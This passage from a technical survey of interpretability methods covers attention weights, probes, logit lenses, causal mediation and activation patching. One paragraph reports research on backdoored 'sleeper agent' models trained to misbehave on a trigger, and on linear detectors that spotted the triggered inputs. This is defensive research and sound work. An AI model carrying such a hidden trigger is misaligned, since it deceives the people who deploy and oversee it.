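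In their second test, they changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and the prediction often barely moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In essence, for each text they solved

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

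JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The search often got close to 0.69. For the review above, it moved attention from "waste" to words such as "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

Changing the attention weights barely affects the prediction when every word has a similar score. The classifier's input to σ is an attention-weighted average of one score per word, θ·h_t. If a three-word text has scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, any set of weights gives an average between −4.7 and −4.5, and a probability of about 0.01. A recurrent network that copied the signal from "waste" into every hidden state would produce scores like these. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes showing that a patient had diabetes. A few words in these notes seemed to carry the evidence, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

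### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by their importance to the model's decision, whatever those states contain. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Some models had two attention layers, one over words and one over sentences, and some had no recurrent network. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer.

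In the recurrent models with two layers, they removed either the sentence with the highest weight or another chosen at random. In 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. In about 8 to 12 per cent, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not. The reverse was rarer, so sentences with high weights do matter more on average. The many unchanged decisions are weak evidence against attention as an explanation, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which may be enough for the model to classify it. Similarly, when two attention heads do the same job, removing only one can make it look unimportant.

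Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Decisions changed after fewer removals in models that mixed each word only with its near neighbours, and after far fewer in models that did not mix words at all. In the models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's last column, although the two groups worked independently. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

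### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but dispute what the altered weights prove. One objection is that Jain and Wallace set these weights directly, separately for each text. In a real model, the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts both together. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the altered weights.

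The other objection is the logical one that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity": attention can provide one explanation of a verdict even if another is possible. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so 179 weights combine into a single number, and many combinations will give the same one. Suppose a review contains both "waste" and "dull", and either would be enough for a negative verdict. A model that puts its weight on "waste" does reach its verdict through that word, even though attention to "dull" would have given the same result.

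That argument works for the review with two damning words, but not if the network has copied the signal from "waste" into the hidden state at "was", because a heat map that highlights "was" would mislead the reader. Shuffling the attention weights can't distinguish these cases, since the prediction stays the same in both.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using the two-class tasks. The table shows F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, for two of the tests and part of a third. The last four columns are for a simple model that processes each word separately and then combines the words using weights from outside the model.

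| Task | Recurrent model, learned attention | Recurrent model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, recurrent model's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
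| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) first replaced learned attention with equal weights. On two news tasks the score fell by less than 0.01, so learned attention added almost nothing, and the paper excluded those tasks. It kept SST, where the result was borderline.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied by chance. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights for those notes less remarkable.

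The third test used the simple model, which did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it had learned itself, and worst with equal weights. The attention weights therefore identify words useful for the task, even to a different model.

For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model meant to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. Its training loss was the difference in predictions minus λ times the difference in attention. On all four tasks they found an adversary with an average attention divergence of at least 0.4 and about the same F1 as the original. On IMDB, one reached a divergence of 0.615, not far below the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905. The diabetes task was harder, and F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. They say that attention can be easy to manipulate, but that the text-by-text search had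 considerably exaggerated how easy.

The last column shows that the adversaries' weights were mostly poor guides for the simple model. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter. It shows that the attended words are informative, but not that the recurrent model relied on them. The IMDB adversary predicted as well as the original while attending to words that helped the simple model much less. Its hidden states must have carried the evidence from elsewhere in the review, as Jain and Wallace feared. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should concern anyone who wants one true account of a model's decision from attention.

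### Faithful or plausible

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. A heat map that highlights "waste" is plausible whether or not the model used the word. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous in a courtroom, where it might mislead a judge about why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

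An explanation that helps people may still be unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answers. They therefore hold that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on human judgements of the explanation or on human labels for the correct answer.

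They also identify the assumptions behind existing tests. Jain and Wallace assume that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies more on the assumption that models which make the same predictions reason the same way. Removal tests like Serrano and Smith's assume that each part of the input contributes independently.

All three are open to doubt. Two programs can sort a list in different ways and always return the same result, so faithful accounts of them should differ. By the same reasoning, the attention of the adversary and of the original could each faithfully describe the model it came from. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that someone will find a counterexample to any method, because every explanation leaves something out. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

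### Two repairs for transformers

Raw attention weights in a transformer can mislead in two further ways. A token with a large weight can still contribute little if its vector is short, as with BERT's separator tokens. And by the upper layers, the vector at a token's position also contains information from other tokens, so the weight on that position doesn't measure the importance of that token alone.

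Kobayashi and colleagues' remedy for the first problem, multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, also applies to translation. Suppose the decoder of a German–English model has just read in "student", and a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the end-of-sentence token, 0.3 to "Schüler" and 0.1 to "ein". If their vectors have lengths 0.5, 3 and 2, the contributions are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. The corrected weights therefore match "student" with "Schüler" instead of the end-of-sentence token, which has the largest raw weight.

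Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on real translations by comparing such matches with word alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with raw weights and 25.0 per cent with the correction. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, this is evidence of plausibility, since people supplied the right answers. The better argument for faithfulness is that the head's output is the sum of these weighted vectors. Length is still an incomplete measure, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and later layers may not use a long vector at all.

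Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed the second problem with attention rollout, which traces attention back to the input. They average the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, W. Because each position also keeps its own vector in the residual stream, they mix W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for a position's link to itself. They then multiply the layers together:

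$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A_L\cdots A_2A_1$$

Take two tokens, "key" and "cabinets", and two layers. In layer 1, "key" attends only to itself and "cabinets" attends only to "key". In layer 2, "cabinets" gives 0.2 to "key" and 0.8 to itself. Mixing in the identity changes the row for "cabinets" to 0.5 and 0.5 in layer 1, and to 0.1 and 0.9 in layer 2. The share of "key" in the final vector at "cabinets" is then

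0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The last layer's raw weight on "key" was only 0.2, but most of what "cabinets" attends to in itself had already mixed with "key".

Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. A path's capacity is its smallest weight instead of the product of its weights. In the example, "key" gets 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and "cabinets" gets 0.5, so the values need not add up to 1.

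They tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a version of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, trained to classify sentiment, they used gradients as the measure instead, and the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The large gain on one small model may not carry over to others.

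Rollout ignores the MLP layers and the value vectors, so a separator token counts at its full attention weight even if its value vector is short. The 2021 analysis of small transformers followed chains of individual heads and included the value matrices. Rollout also favours early tokens in next-token models, because later positions can always attend to them, and Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and measured how precisely it picked out the relevant part of the input. On a question-answering set, rollout scored 23.1, against 73.7 for a method based on changing attention and observing the output.

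### Where the argument stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use rollout, often while stating its limits. *GMAR* (2025) adds gradients to it for vision transformers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that plain rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest, so a photograph of a dog and a cat would get the same map whether the answer was "dog" or "cat". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words like "influence" only to describe the contents of the multiplied tables, not how the hidden states change.

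Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention as explanation in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, arguing that the formal arguments against it are incorrect. They isolate the part of each attention matrix that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it has a causal role in tasks that require context. Their defense of this filtered version is compatible with much of the case against raw heat maps. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments.

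A recent experiment on next-token models gives the sceptics qualified support. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. Earlier results had suggested that such tokens help a model retain context. At a distance of five tokens, attention to them rose by 16 to 24 per cent. Performance did not change in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, seemed to get worse in a 3-billion-parameter one, and showed no net change in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not how much attention they receive. If so, methods that save memory by discarding tokens that receive little attention may discard important ones.

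The models are small, and the LLaMA results come from two random seeds each. Dangal and Shakya also didn't confirm that attention had shifted at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where they report no effect on behaviour. A uniform push in every head tests whether more attention to a class of words helps, but it can't show whether the attention a model already gives to one word explains one output.

Kadem and Zheng take a middle position, in which researchers use attention patterns to form hypotheses and test them by intervening on heads. Few people on either side would now defend a raw heat map as sufficient evidence of why a model made a prediction. The two sides still disagree about whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits. If it does, the results with altered weights count heavily against attention. They count much less if a partial account is enough, and whether attention provides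 one then depends on the model and the task.

They also differ on whether attention is worth improving as an explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers should care whether attention is faithful when other methods already measure the importance of inputs directly. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* offers one reply for rollout, which is that attention helps carry information to the classifier, whereas gradient-based maps are further from that computation.

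## Probes, the logit lens and causal mediation: what hidden states contain and what the model uses

An attention pattern can show that a head moves information from a verb to its direct object, but not what that information is. To find out, researchers examined the hidden states, the vectors a network computes at each word or token. In a transformer, these are the residual stream vectors between layers.

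The simplest kind of probe is linear. To look for parts of speech, a researcher records the hidden state h at every word of some labelled sentences in one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the researcher trains only a matrix W and a constant b to predict the labels:

$$\hat y=\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

With only two classes, the probe computes one weighted sum of the numbers in h. If h has two numbers and the weights are 1 and −1, the state (3, 1) scores 2, which might mean "noun", and (1, 2) scores −1, which might mean "verb". If the probe also labels words in new sentences well, a weighted sum is enough to extract parts of speech from that layer.

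### A syntax tree in the distances between words

A part-of-speech probe classifies one word at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the hidden states of a sentence together contain its whole grammatical tree. Htut and colleagues had failed to find the whole tree in any single attention head. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post on this work, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links from "was" despite being right next to it in the sentence. These distances determine the tree, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

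The structural probe is a matrix B that transforms every hidden state. It defines a squared distance between words i and j:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts B until these squared distances match the tree distances d_T in sentences that people have parsed. For a sentence s, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|$$

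where |s| is the number of words.

In "the cat sat", "the" depends on "cat" and "cat" depends on "sat". Suppose the hidden states are (1, 0, 4) for "the", (0, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1, 4) for "sat". The squared distance between "the" and "sat" is 2, while each is 17 from "cat", so the distances don't match the tree. If B drops the third number, the squared distances become 1 from "the" to "cat", 1 from "cat" to "sat" and 2 from "the" to "sat", which equal the number of links between the words in the tree. Squaring helps because the two links are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. To recover a tree, the researchers computed the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. A second probe, trained so that the squared length of each transformed hidden state matches the word's depth in the tree, is used to determine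 which word of a linked pair depends on the other.

They tested BERT and ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, on newspaper sentences. The table gives the share of correct links, ignoring direction, and how often the depth probe found each sentence's main word.

| Hidden states | Correct links | Main word found |
|---|---|---|
| None (link each word to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
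| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained recurrent layer is the most useful comparison because it mixes words together as ELMo does, so the 17-point gap between it and ELMo's first layer must come from training. The tree also takes up few dimensions, since accuracy stopped improving once B mapped the states from 768 or 1,024 dimensions to 64 or 128.

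Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep network trained as a probe would almost certainly parse more accurately. They chose a restricted probe because it tests a precise claim about the geometry of the hidden states. It does not test whether BERT uses this geometry when it predicts a word.

### Which layer knows what

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used probes to compare layers. Older language software worked in stages, tagging parts of speech first, then parsing, then working out who did what to whom. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT's 24-layer version follows a similar order. For each of eight tasks, they trained one probe on the initial word vectors, another on those plus layer 1, another on those plus layers 1 and 2, and so on. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the average layer at which the probe begins to succeed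 is

$$\bar E=\frac{\sum_{\ell\ge 1}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell\ge 1}\Delta_\ell}$$

For instance, if a task's score rises from 60 to 70, 85 and 90 over three layers, the improvements are 10, 15 and 5. The average layer, weighted by improvement, is (1 × 10 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 5)/30, or about 1.8. The researchers also trained a probe that learned how heavily to weight each layer.

Both measures gave the traditional order: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links, the roles of participants, and coreference. The smaller BERT showed the same general order. Syntax tended to depend on a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them. The order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. In later layers, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation,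 the sports team.

But these averages also depend on how hard the examples are. The probes solved many examples in the first seven layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to shortcuts based on shallow statistics. A task with many easy examples will therefore seem to belong to an early layer. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) found no conclusive support for separating tasks by layer. Using a probe that also took account of token position, random seed and stage of training, they found stronger regularities than layer depth.

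### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A hidden state usually preserves which word it came from. A probe with enough capacity could therefore learn from its training labels that "cat" is a noun, as if it were compiling a dictionary, and its accuracy would reveal little about the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might have tag 17 wherever it appears. No language model has any reason to represent these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They define

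$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table shows the results for ELMo's first layer with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

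The first two probes look equally good on real tags, but the larger one can memorise almost any labelling. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't help, while cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy. In the task of finding the word that each word depends on, the probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 93.0 per cent on random rules and 92.3 per cent on real grammar.

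Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, but not that it did. Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe with any task that can be solved by looking up each word.

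Random tags are supposed to measure the probe alone, but hidden states that make words easy to identify also raise the control score. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses prompts to draw out a property got 74.48 per cent of random part-of-speech tags right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. Selectivity is a useful warning about powerful probes, but it can't exactly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

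### Removing a property

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked what happens when it is gone. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction it used from every hidden state. For a probe with a single direction w, the new state is

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), then h·w is 7 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the new state is (3, 4) − 3.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5). The two numbers in every word's new state add up to zero, so the old probe gives every word the same score. A new probe may still predict the property from other directions. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure until linear probes did no better than always guessing the most common label.

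They applied this to the last layer of BERT's 12-layer version and checked how well the model still predicted words. Removing directions might do damage whatever the directions encode, so they also removed the same number at random. Without any removal, the model predicted 94 per cent of words correctly. (That is so high because BERT could read the word it was predicting.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
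|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The clearest case is part of speech with 12 tags, where removing the property lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by about 4. When the researchers hid the word being predicted, which is how BERT is trained, accuracy still fell from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent. Most of the drop was on small grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3. In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a".

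The result for grammatical links is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues count these links as important too. They had to remove nearly the whole hidden state, and random removal did almost as much damage. With the words hidden, both removals gave an accuracy of 4.67 per cent.

A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, but removing them from the last layer did not harm the model's prediction of hidden words. The model may still use them in earlier layers, since removing them from the middle layers did affect its predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

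The researchers also repeated the test layer by layer, and the results seemed to contradict Tenney's order. Tenney had found part of speech in the earliest layers, but with the words visible, removing it did the most damage in layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. The two findings may be compatible, because when the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, later layers rebuilt most of it. A small loss after an early removal may therefore mean only that the model could recover the information. For the same reason, as Barez and colleagues point out, unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the model was not using the property.

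This method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove correlated properties. To check for the second problem, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but reached only 73.8 per cent for grammatical links, so removing those links had also removed other information.

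For some purposes, it is enough to know that hidden states contain a piece of information. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A linear detector, built from pairs of prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. A safety filter can use such a detector even if nobody knows how the model produces the behaviour. However, the hidden states for triggered and ordinary inputs were unusually far apart in this case, so the task was easier than finding a problem that nobody planted.

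### The logit lens

A probe needs labels for a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs neither. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix W_U to the residual stream after layer ℓ, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

Suppose a three-layer model has read "the cat sat on the", and its output vocabulary contains only "mat" and "dog". The residual stream has two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "mat" and the second as the score for "dog".

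| After layer | Residual stream | "mat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | (1.5, 1) | 62% | 38% |
| 3 (the real output) | (3, 0.5) | 92% | 8% |

The model's top prediction changes at layer 2, and the new prediction then becomes more probable. In real models, early layers tend to give vague predictions that later layers narrow down. Barez and colleagues describe a typical case in which a 12-layer model is given the tokens A B C A B. The token C might enter the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and become the top prediction only at the end. With more complicated patterns, the predictions may stay spread over many tokens until the last few layers.

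The method assumes that every layer stores its prediction in the form that the unembedding reads. This is often roughly true because each layer adds to the same vector, but training doesn't require it. A second model might store its evidence for "mat" in the second number until the last layer. Its state after layer 2 is (1, 1.5), and layer 3 adds (2, −1) to reach the same final state, (3, 0.5). After layer 2 the logit lens gives "dog" 62 per cent, although the state contains the same evidence for "mat" as in the first model. The lens can therefore give nonsense on models whose middle layers are organised very differently from their output, even when the information is there.

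### Later lenses

The tuned lens, developed by Belrose and colleagues, learns a translation for each layer before it applies the unembedding:

$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U(W_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts W_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. For the second toy model, the trained W_ℓ would swap the two numbers, and the lens would correctly give "mat" 62 per cent after layer 2.

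A translator trained to reproduce the final answer may compute the answer itself from clues in the hidden state, which is the same problem that control tasks were meant to measure. According to Barez and colleagues, the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

The Jacobian lens, proposed by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, doesn't train a translator to match the final prediction. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final state at the same position and at later ones, and averages this over many prompts:

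$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

It then normalises J_ℓh_ℓ and applies the unembedding. Because it includes later positions, the lens can detect a word that the model is disposed to produce later, which makes it useful for tasks with several steps of reasoning. Researchers can also push the model towards a concept by adding the directions the lens identifies to the residual stream. The lens's readings are noisy in early layers and come to match the model's output in the last ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth. Like the other two lenses, it reads out single tokens, so "photo" could refer to photographs or be the first part of "photoperiodism".

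Two other methods describe hidden states in natural language. Patchscopes (2024) copies a hidden state into a separate prompt, such as one that repeats a series of words, and lets the model continue the text. The model wasn't trained on transplanted states, which can distort the answer. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about hidden states, but the model may reconstruct the original text from the state and answer from that. Recent studies found this kind of shortcut to be common. A fluent description is therefore not enough evidence of what the state represents.

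### Causal mediation in GPT-2

Probes and lenses read hidden states, and amnesic probing deletes part of them. Vig and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, replaced activations with those from a different sentence. Statisticians use mediation analysis to divide a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. Here the treatment was a changed word in the text, and the mediator was a neuron or an attention head in GPT-2, a model that predicts the next token.

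One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". They measured gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which I'll call y. They then compared three ways of changing the computation:

- For the total effect, they replaced "nurse" with "man" and let the whole model respond.
- For the direct effect, they replaced "nurse" with "man" but held the mediator at the value it had taken for "nurse".
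- For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the text but gave the mediator the value it takes for "man".

Each effect is the new ratio divided by the original one, minus 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ratio y is 0.2 for "nurse" and 10 for "man". The total effect is then 10/0.2 − 1 = 49. If y is 9.8 when the input changes to "man" but one neuron keeps its "nurse" value, the direct effect is 48. If y rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when the input stays "nurse" and only that neuron takes its "man" value, the indirect effect is 0.5. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, because a neuron's influence can depend on the rest of the network.

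To study attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" makes "she" the nurse, and "was screaming" makes her the farmer. They ran GPT-2 on the same sentence with "he" in place of "she", copied a head's attention weights from that run into the original run, and measured how the odds of the two continuations changed. Most of the indirect effect came from a small share of the heads, mainly in the middle layers.

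This is better evidence about attention than a heat map, because the researchers changed only the attention weights and the prediction changed. It also avoids one weakness of Jain and Wallace's altered weights, since the model had produced the new weights for a nearly identical sentence. The result covers only one kind of bias in a narrow set of sentences. As with removing heads, testing components one at a time can miss overlaps between them. Elazar and colleagues point out that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

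### From mediation to activation patching

Researchers can measure the indirect effect with a procedure that later researchers called activation patching. They run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the second run's output moves towards the first's. The activation can be a neuron, a head's output or the whole residual stream at one position. Vi-CD's search for a zebra circuit used the same kind of swap on the connections between components. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, an open-source library that makes such tests easy to run by letting researchers store, change or replace activations while a model is running.

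Patching can also test a probe. Instead of the whole hidden state, a researcher copies only the part along the probe's direction w. If h₁ comes from an input with the property and h₂ from one without it, the patched state is

$$h_2'=h_2+\frac{(h_1-h_2)\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

With h₁ = (3, 4), h₂ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 0), the patched state is (3, 0), which takes its first number from h₁ and its second from h₂. If the model now behaves as though the input had the property, the direction carries information that the model uses. Amnesic probing tests whether the model needs the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to change the model's behaviour.

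Patching also has limitations. It can reveal only the effect of whatever differs between the two inputs, so comparing "nurse" with "man" won't reveal a component that responds to both words in the same way. The result can also depend on which layer, position and component researchers choose to patch. A patched state can still be one that no real text would produce, even though both of its parts came from real runs.

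*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines patching with probes and control tasks. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

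## Reverse engineering small attention-only transformers

Patching can show that a head matters to a prediction, but learning what the head computes requires reading its weights. Olah's team had done this for curve detectors in an image network. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues, a group Olah led at the AI company Anthropic, tried it on language models. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers, so they started with models with no layers and worked up to two.

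### What they left out

The models have attention layers but no MLP layers. Attention heads were unlike anything in an image network, and studying them alone kept the mathematics simple. The researchers had also made much less progress with MLP layers, which they call a major weakness of the work.

Their equations also leave out biases and layer normalisation, but these omissions matter less. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. Most of that operation is linear, so the researchers could merge it into the neighbouring weights. The nonlinear part divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which differs from token to token. The trained models did use layer normalisation, so the equations describe them only up to this rescaling.

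Most of the models have 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. They add positional information only when computing queries and keys, so a head's attention can depend on position even though the residual stream contains no position vectors.

### No layers: a table of token pairs

A transformer with no layers looks up the vector for the current token and converts it straight into scores for the next one. If t is a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other, the scores are

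$$W_U W_E\,t$$

where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "keep", "in" and "mind", in that order, and a residual stream of two numbers:

$$W_E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_U=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_UW_E=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of the product belongs to a current token and each row to a possible next token. After "keep", the score for "in" is 2 and the others are 0. After "in", the score for "mind" is 1, which the softmax turns into a probability of 58 per cent.

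A transformer with no attention layers can't use earlier tokens, so the best it can do is match how often each token follows the current one in the training text. The product of its embedding and unembedding matrices also appears in the equations of every larger transformer, because the residual stream always provides a direct path from the embedding to the output. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models this term often helps predict pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

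### One layer: adding up the paths

An attention head multiplies the residual stream by a value matrix W_V and later by an output matrix W_O. Nothing nonlinear happens between the two, so they act as a single matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. Queries and keys only ever meet in a dot product, so their matrices also combine into one, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. (The division by the square root of the key length can go into W_Q.)

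After one attention layer, the residual stream at position i holds the token's own embedding plus whatever each head added. Multiplying this sum by W_U is the same as multiplying each part by W_U and adding the results:

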